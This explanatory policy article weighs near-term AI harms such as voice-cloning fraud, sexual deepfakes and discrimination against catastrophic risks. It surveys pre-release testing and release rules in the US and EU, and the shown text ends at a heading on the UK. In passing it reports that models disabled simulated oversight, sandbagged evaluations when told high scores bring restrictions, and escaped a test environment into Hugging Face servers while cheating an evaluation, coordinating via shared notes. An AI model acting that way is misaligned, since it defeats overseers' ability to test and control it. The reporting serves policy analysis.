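# Weighing near-term AI harms against catastrophic risks in pre-release testing and release restrictions

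## Near-term harms, catastrophic risks and the decisions made before release

Pre-release testing checks an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour before people outside the company that built it can use it. A release restriction is a decision to withhold the model, delay it, remove some of its functions or limit who may use it. Companies and governments apply both mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models write text and code, produce images and voices, and carry out tasks on a computer. Testers have limited time, and the possible harms range from ones that happen to people every day to ones that have never happened but might kill a great many people. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to divide effort between them.

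### Two kinds of risk

Near-term harm is harm from AI that is already happening (more exactly, "present harm") or likely soon. In voice-cloning fraud, for example, a criminal uses recordings of someone's voice to clone it, then rings that person's mother or employer and asks for money. Another example is the sexual deepfake, a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person. Schools have reported pupils making them of classmates with "nudify" apps, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them.

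Catastrophic risk is a chance of very large and often irreversible loss. For example, a model might coach an untrained person through making and spreading a dangerous pathogen. One or more AI systems might also come to operate outside anyone's control, in a way that is extremely difficult or impossible to reverse.

Writers set very different thresholds for large-scale harm. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper counts as a major AI-enabled terror event anything that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold he takes from certain frontier AI laws. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. *The AI Risk Spectrum*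 (2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. A claim that catastrophe is likely or unlikely is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which threshold the speaker is using.

The two kinds of risk differ in four separate respects: probability, size, reversibility and the quality of the evidence. Someone will almost certainly lose money to a cloned voice tomorrow, but it is unclear how much a particular new model would add to that harm. Experts disagree about whether a catastrophe involving pathogens or loss of control will ever occur. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who put the chance of catastrophe by late 2030, if nobody takes new precautions, at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures are averages of belief,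 and they mention forecasting tournaments that produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments asked about the chance of 800 million deaths, so different definitions of catastrophe explain part of the gap.

Harms that each ruin a single household, such as fraud, can add up to very large losses. Internet crime cost Americans nearly $21 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to FBI figures in Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an account of the five-yearly AI100 study that Stanford University convenes. The AI100 panel attributed much of the increase to AI. Five years of losses at the 2025 level would total about $100 billion, the point at which Saeri and colleagues start to call losses catastrophic, though AI accounts for only part of that sum.

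Both small and large harms can be irreversible. A bank can sometimes refund a stolen transfer, but nobody can recall every copy of a sexual deepfake, so the harm to the person it depicts may be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* draws a similar distinction among catastrophes, using "existential" for those from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a tyranny that nobody could remove.

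The evidence is incomplete for both near-term harms and catastrophic risks. Cases of AI fraud and sexual deepfakes are plentiful, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are, partly because embarrassed victims keep quiet. Infobae reports that fake intimate images rose 1,600% between 2023 and 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many victims there were. For pathogens, testers have precise measurements of abilities related to the risk, but not of the risk itself. One model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. It is much harder to find out whether such help would enable a novice to make a weapon, because researchers who tried it might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. They mostly test harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones.

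A harm can be both near-term and catastrophic, since the first term describes when it happens and the second how large it is. Casper sees credible risks of a major incident "within months, or a year or two, if not now". The same kind of harm can also appear under both headings. The panel of Saeri and colleagues gave false information, already a very familiar AI harm, a 12.8% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions a related distinction in the literature between "decisive" existential risks, which happen in a single event, and "accumulative" ones, which build up from smaller damage. It describes the sorting of such risks in general as fairly subjective.

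### The state of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest official survey of these risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated members of its advisory panel. The report groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" effects of wide deployment, and it makes no policy recommendations. The table gives its findings as of late 2025.

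| Risk | What the evidence showed | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, extortion, sexual deepfakes | Many documented cases; in one study listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Influence and manipulation | In experiments, AI text can change beliefs as well as human writing does | Its effect outside the laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; one system found 77% of the flaws planted in a competition | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
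| Biological and chemical weapons | Models match or beat experts on many knowledge tests | How far materials and hands-on skill still stop novices |
| Unreliable behaviour | Invented facts, flawed code, misleading advice | How to test AI agents, which act with little supervision |
| Loss of control | Models disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests | Likelihood, on which experts are far apart |
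| Jobs | No effect on total employment; weaker demand for early-career workers in some occupations | The scale of future losses |
| Human autonomy | Signs of weaker critical thinking; more loneliness among a small share of users of companion apps | Long-term effects |

The 2026 edition of this survey is deliberately narrower than the 2025 edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It keeps to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability and is meant to complement work on broader concerns by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has since published its *Preliminary Report*. Anyone who uses the list above alone to decide how to divide effort will therefore miss discrimination altogether.

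It is also out of date, because its evidence stops before December 2025, when nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. According to Infobae, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left their isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the models to do this; they were trying to cheat on an evaluation. The incident was still some way short of an irreversible loss of control, but it means that cyberattacks by AI systems acting on their own are no longer hypothetical.

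### One model on its way to release

Suppose a company has just trained a model, here called Heron, that writes code, imitates voices, edits photographs and answers questions about laboratory work. The company has twelve testers and wants to launch Heron in three months, both as a chatbot for the public and as a service that other firms can build into their products.

What testers can learn depends on whether they test the model or the product built around it. Heron, the model, is a very large set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. The chatbot is a product that combines the model with a screen to type into, filters on requests and answers, access to the web, and rules about who may open an account. Bengio and colleagues draw the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system that OpenAI has built around several models. Testing a model shows what it can do, but the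 results may not match those from testing a product in use, which shows what happens to the people who use it. In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

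A company that does all its testing before launch will tend to learn more about weapons than about users' dependence on its chatbot. An expert in a closed room can check whether Heron can troubleshoot a virology procedure. Finding out whether a lonely fifteen-year-old will come to depend on the chatbot takes months of real use, because the answer depends on both the product and how fifteen-year-olds respond to it. Some near-term harms are quick to test for, however. For example, a tester can ask Heron to undress someone in a photograph.

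The company must then choose what to test for. Many developers have a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which lists the dangers they look for and what they will do if they find them. Most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on hacking, and on AI that acts by itself. A minority include discrimination or child sexual exploitation, and Bengio and colleagues note that sexual images made without consent get less emphasis. The number of testers is limited. If Heron's company follows the usual pattern and puts nine of its twelve testers on weapons and hacking, three remain to cover all the harms that will happen in the first week. A company that had just been through a scandal over sexual images might do the reverse and release its chatbot without careful testing on virology. Testing can also cause harm. To measure how well Heron hacks, someone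 has to let it try, usually with its ordinary safeguards off, and the Hugging Face breach began in such a test.

Heron's makers can do all the testing themselves, but they have an interest in the result. In the United States they can also give the model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had agreements with five large developers. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, they supply versions with reduced safeguards, so in those cases CAISI is not testing the product the public will get. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI's core work covers hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and that it has no permanent legal standing. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported on an even narrower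 White House framework in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

A government tester's remit therefore largely determines what it looks for. CAISI could test Heron without anyone in government checking how readily it clones a voice, while a consumer-protection agency doing the same job would have little reason to employ virologists. Resources matter too, and CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big companies, the analyst Jessica Ji told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Testers can also lose access to models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not submit new models to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI. The institute had regained access by October, according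 to *AI #190*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter. A later issue, *AI #197*, mentions another arrangement, in which OpenAI lets some outside evaluators work from inside the company.

Someone has to decide which test results count as a warning. For catastrophic risks, developers commonly write "if-then" commitments, such as a promise to add specified protections before release if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Few frameworks put an explicit number on the risk they will accept. In 2025 several companies applied extra safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed such a threshold, although they had not confirmed that it had. Passing a test is also weak evidence of safety, because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, and in experiments some have scored lower when told that a high score would bring restrictions.

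Near-term harms need a different kind of warning, based on how often they occur. If Heron gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations and holds 100 million conversations a day, it does so a thousand times a day. No single test result looks alarming, and somebody has to decide what rate is too high. The company also has a launch date and competitors. If Heron scores close to the threshold on virology, further tests will take weeks, which may reduce the time available for measuring everyday error rates. Similarly, if the company discovers late that its photo editor generates nude images of children from photos, dealing with that would take time from virology testing.

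At the end, the company can release Heron as it stands or with safeguards, such as filters, user monitoring or the removal of voice imitation. It can also use staged access, releasing the model to selected users first and to wider groups later. Gold reports that Anthropic did this with its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, restricting it to approved organisations and citing its hacking abilities. Other options are to delay Heron's release or to withhold the model from the public altogether, perhaps while still using it internally.

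These options do not protect equally against both kinds of risk. Removing voice imitation would immediately reduce fraud but not the risk from pathogens, while blocking questions about pathogens would hinder honest biologists and do nothing about fraud. Casper argues that a developer cannot both minimise risk and maximise legitimate usefulness. Staged access gives banks and power companies time to repair their software before attackers have the same tool. It also delays harm to the public, but vetted engineers at a bank will not reveal how the chatbot treats a lonely teenager, so developers will not find that out until the wider launch. Public attention is also limited, and parents who read that a company has held back a model for fear of hackers may never reach the paragraph about sexual images.

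If the company publishes Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can download and alter it, and no one can recall it. Casper says that a search of Hugging Face turns up 15,000 models that users have retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. For an open-weight model, the decision before release is nearly the last one its developer can make about preventing harm, whether from fraud and sexual deepfakes or from weapons.

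### Who disagrees

The disagreement over these decisions is partly about how likely disaster is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper on arguments for existential risk from AI, states that doubts about those arguments affect the relative priority of immediate and distant harms. But people who agree on the odds may still disagree about what to do.

Advocates of action on present harms want testing and law to start with the people AI is already hurting. Many of them also make the distraction claim, which is that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Safety advocates want binding limits on development or release because of catastrophic risk. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development does more good than harm and that governments and companies should resist most restrictions. Others want one policy for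 both kinds of risk, arguing that much of the same testing, reporting and safeguarding helps with both. The AI100 panel comes closest to this last view. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the panel's conclusions that risks that once looked like science fiction are emerging and that the older ethical concerns need more attention than before.

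## What the United States tests for and restricts

No US federal statute requires developers to test general-purpose AI models before release. The federal government relies instead on an executive order, voluntary agreements with developers and, in one case in June 2026, export controls. These measures all concern national security, especially hacking. Separate laws on fraud, discrimination and harm to children mostly apply to products already in use.

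### The order of 2 June 2026

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office, and his own AI orders dealt largely with deregulation and state laws. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It is the first of his AI orders to give the government a role in assessing advanced models' security capabilities, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026).

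The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well a model can hack. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies that threshold to each model after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

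The developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, can ask the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. If the NSA director decides that it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing Heron to "other trusted partners", such as a bank that wants to find security holes in its own software. The company and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before public release as news reports often say, and the order sets no date for public release. It also gives no criteria for choosing partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

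The order puts partners first because it is mainly about defending computer systems. Another section requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. Officials must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Heron's designation does not depend on its other abilities. The benchmark would not measure whether it could coach a novice through growing a virus or clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Under the order, the Attorney General must give priority to certain fraud and identity crimes, but only where someone uses AI in connection with breaking into a computer. That priority would not cover a criminal who clones a woman's voice and calls her mother for money, because the scam involves no break-in.

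Developers take part voluntarily. The order bars anyone from reading its section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that companies can enforce against the government, so a developer whose review ran to 40 days could not sue for breach of the 30-day limit.

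### The signing Trump called off in May

Trump had been expected to sign a nearly identical order in late May. The White House had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Some accounts wrongly date the order itself to 21 May.

The reports of who objected are second-hand. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing CBS News and Axios, reports that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, lobbied Trump directly. The White House has not confirmed this. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted a review of only 14 days.

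The draft that Trump abandoned allowed 90 days for the review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a launch. He had checked with the lawyers that the order meant calendar days.

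It is less clear whether the review was ever meant to be mandatory. Tech Jacks Solutions describes the original draft as mandatory, while Federal News Network describes the 90-day review as voluntary. The White House went through several drafts, so an early one may well have been mandatory. But if Lennett is right that the May draft nearly matched the final one, the version Trump declined to sign was probably voluntary.

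Sacks also wrote that the framework would apply only to models representing "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to routine updates. The signed order contains no such limit. Officials could get the same result by setting the secret threshold high enough, but nobody outside the process could check whether they had.

### From the order to practice

The government restricted two models before its framework existed. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Export controls legally limit the supply of technology to foreigners and do not depend on the June order. Later that month, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of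 American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The model debuted on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before release.

The foundation's essay concludes that a programme presented as voluntary is an involuntary licensing regime. That description fits Anthropic's case best, because the government used legal force. OpenAI seems to have complied with a request, although that is harder to refuse when the same officials have just pulled a competitor's product. Google's disclosure is consistent with ordinary cooperation.

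On 4 August officials showed the framework to a group of companies at the White House. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were relying partly on memory in September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration had still not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what remained unknown.

Most public knowledge of the framework therefore comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' August report, also titled *Scoop* (2026), describes a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". National security risks could include biological weapons, although the order's own benchmark measures only hacking. One person familiar with the process told Axios that the government was in effect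 telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

Officials have asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the company logs everyone who uses it, and even the company's employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model together.

The limits on employees are unusual because many earlier proposals ignored internal deployment, as Nolan (2026) observes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. But they last at most 30 days, shortly before launch. OpenAI's researchers traced the July Hugging Face breach to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into something like a message board, where the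 agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A review that starts a month before launch can miss a problem that begins this early in testing. The framework also doesn't provide for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios.

The framework does not cover open-weight models. If Heron's developer planned to publish the weights, it would have no voluntary review to join, even though nobody can undo such a release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering an extension to open-weight models. An extension would still miss many of the models that worry American officials, because it would depend on Chinese developers choosing to cooperate. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying that "China doesn't care about" the American government's good graces.

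Critics with different aims have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Some smaller developers are unhappy even with the exemption for open-weight models, because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

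### What CAISI tests for

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its five agreements are with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI's remit is wider than the June order's, because its core work includes biological and chemical weapons. Heron's developer could therefore ask CAISI to test the model's answers on virology, which the NSA's benchmark would not cover.

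CAISI has much less say over what happens next. The order does not name it and gives its parent agency only a consulting role in designing the framework. The NSA director decides which models count as covered.

CAISI can also examine models that nobody has submitted, as long as the weights are public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which looked at how easily attackers could hijack them and how readily they complied with malicious requests. Such evaluations can warn users but come too late to affect the release.

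CAISI's core work does not cover discrimination, sexual deepfakes or children's dependence on chatbots. This is partly a matter of expertise, since testing a hiring tool well requires people who know employment law and the employer's applicants. But no other federal body checks general-purpose models for these harms before release.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) does not list Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, among the signatories.

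Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also asks companies to make sure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

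Unlike the June order, the accord covers biological and chemical dangers and applies while a company is still training a model, which is when the trouble that led to the Hugging Face breach began. However, the accord carries no penalties. It does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its word. It also does not require anyone to hold a model back after a bad audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that turning the commitments into law may make sense.

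Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The companies will therefore work out the standards largely among themselves, and the first audits are still to come.

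### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than any federal measure because it is binding. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

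The words "single incident" exclude most present harm. Americans' losses to internet crime in 2025 were about 21 times the law's financial threshold, but they came from a very large number of separate frauds. Even if a gang used cloned voices to steal more than $1 billion, the theft would probably fall outside the definition, because people would have directed the model throughout.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and responds to catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a developer breaking its own framework. If Heron's developer publishes an honest report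 describing a serious danger and follows its framework, the law gives the state no power to stop the launch.

New York came closer to such a power. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law, including its threshold of 50 people. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier bill, SB 315, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) grouped with these two in June as "recent and pending state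 laws".

Axios reports that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. In California, for example, a developer must report losing control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage at Hugging Face was to computer systems.

### Laws on present harms

The laws on present harms usually apply to the company that runs a product, regardless of who built the model. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. An operator can't let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Injured users can sue. The requirement for a suicide procedure comes closest to a condition on release, but an operator can meet it without testing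 how lonely fifteen-year-olds respond to the product over several months.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including sexual deepfakes made with AI. Platforms must remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request, but others may have copied an image by the time the victim finds it. The act doesn't stop developers from releasing photo editors that make clothed people appear nude.

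In 2024, Colorado passed the broadest state law on algorithmic discrimination. As enacted, it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It also required most companies using such systems to assess their effects at least once a year. These duties suit the problem, because a general-purpose model can be harmless in a recipe app but discriminatory when an employer uses it to rank applicants.

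A federal executive order of December 2025 criticised that law by name and created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI rules, but not child-safety laws. Among protections against present harms, those for children are therefore politically much safer than those against discrimination.

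### Bills before Congress

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that this work belongs in an agency that people can see and question, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian body could publish its methods and results more easily than the NSA can, but it would not test for more kinds of harm unless Congress told it to.

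According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would copy provisions from the California, New York and Illinois measures, override the states' own rules and strengthen CAISI. A federal law closely based on California's would extend its reporting duties nationwide. It would also keep the "single incident" definition, include no power to block a release, and prevent a state such as New York from returning to the stricter original version of its measure.

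Democratic proposals from November 2026 combine model testing with consumer protection and liability, which would cover both kinds of risk in one law. People can sue only after someone has been hurt, but a developer that expects to pay damages for fraud or harm to children has a reason to test for them before launch, even if no regulator requires it. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

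The table sets out the American position in December 2026.

| Harm | Testing or duties before release | Handling afterwards | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Voluntary federal review of closed models; CAISI tests; company controls under the accord; risk reports in California | Criminal law | Federal review of open-weight models; review early in development |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI tests; company controls under the accord; risk reports in California | Criminal law; reports of serious incidents to California | The June order's benchmark |
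| Models escaping human control | Company controls under the accord; risk reports in California | Incident reports to California, generally after death or injury | Public reporting of breaches like the one at Hugging Face |
| Voice-cloning fraud | None required | Fraud law | How easily a model clones a voice |
| Sexual deepfakes | None required | Criminal law; removal within 48 hours | Whether a photo editor can make them |
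| Chatbots and children | A suicide-response procedure in California | Break reminders; lawsuits | Tests of dependence over months of use |
| Discrimination | None required of a general-purpose model | Civil rights law; state rules for companies using AI | Federal testing of models for bias |

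## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China cover the two kinds of risk

The US government relies on voluntary agreements for testing before release. The European Union (EU) legally requires developers of the most capable models to assess certain risks, and in China companies must get official approval before launching public chatbots. The United Kingdom has recruited leading researchers to test frontier models but has given them no power to act on the results.

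### What the EU counts as a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for models and for the products built around them, which it calls systems. Heron would therefore fall under one set of rules and its chatbot under another. The strictest rules for models apply to those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

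A risk is systemic only if it meets three conditions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the EU's official guidance. First, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market. Third, that impact must be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. Unlike California, the EU sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so AI propaganda that distorted a national election could qualify even if no one died.

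Developers can show that they meet their duties by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, guidance that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still find another way to comply with the Act.

Before release, every signatory must assess four risks: that the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack; that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut it down; that it enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks; and that it manipulates large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the developer defines measurable levels of capability and decides in advance what safeguards each level requires. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and adds a safety margin in case its tests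 missed something.

If Heron's developer judges any of these risks unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. The same commitment applies to further development and the company's own use of the model, which the American federal review barely covers. However, the developer writes the criteria and applies them itself. It must justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, but it does not need the office's approval to release the model.

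### The dispute over fundamental rights

The drafters and civil society groups disagreed about whether every signatory should have to assess the risks of discrimination and invasions of privacy. The third draft, in March 2025, put these risks on an optional list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act itself gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. It blamed a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk counts only if high-impact capabilities cause it.

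In a joint letter that CDT (2025) also published, civil society groups warned that the draft would be useless as a model for technical standards because it did not tell developers where to start looking for rights violations. They also said the draft departed from an international consensus, citing the series of scientific reports that Bengio chairs. That argument is weaker now that the 2026 edition leaves out bias and privacy.

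The experts who chaired the drafting defended the narrow reading by saying it comes from the law itself. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they call the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They wrote the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. There is also a practical case for their position, because an employer can discriminate against women with a cheap, old model, so testing only the newest models for bias would miss much of the problem.

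A popular frontier model can carry the same bias into thousands of products at once, and most of the firms that build those products have less money for testing than the model's developer. The Code recognises that a risk can grow with a model's reach, but it treats reach only as a contributing characteristic, while a link to frontier capabilities is essential. A very widespread harm can therefore fail the Code's test for systemic risk if older models cause it too.

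The final Code, published in July 2025, partly addressed the critics' concerns by requiring developers to draw on a list of examples when they look for further systemic risks. The list includes threats to non-discrimination, privacy and public mental health, as well as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Developers then decide which of these risks meet the three conditions. Heron's developer would have to consider discrimination, but it could conclude that the risk was not specific to frontier capabilities and assess it no further, which it could not do with pathogens.

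### EU rules on hiring tools and sexual deepfakes

The Act deals with discrimination mainly through its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software for ranking job applicants. Companies that supply these systems must look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

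The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made this change, gives practical reasons for it. Technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. Existing equality law still protects job applicants in the meantime, but they have to find out that software discriminated against them before they can complain. The regulation also makes voluntary bias testing easier by letting developers of other AI models use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect discrimination.

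The EU acted faster on sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers "nudify" apps, as well as general photo editors if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the supplier has not taken adequate steps to prevent them. Heron's developer could hardly know whether its editor met this standard without trying to make it undress people, so in practice the ban requires a test before launch. The developer may still build a model that can make such images, as long as the product has adequate safeguards.

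Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still available in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, but the fines will probably worry a large developer with European customers more than an anonymous website that can move to another address.

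The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, with enforcement by the AI Office possible from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Since August 2026 the Commission has therefore been able to demand documents from Heron's developer, run its own tests on the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or recall it. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, less than half the maximum for breaching the sexual deepfake ban.

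The AI Office needs expert staff to use these powers well. When the Code came out, its chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also complained that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

### What the UK tests, and why it cannot stop a release

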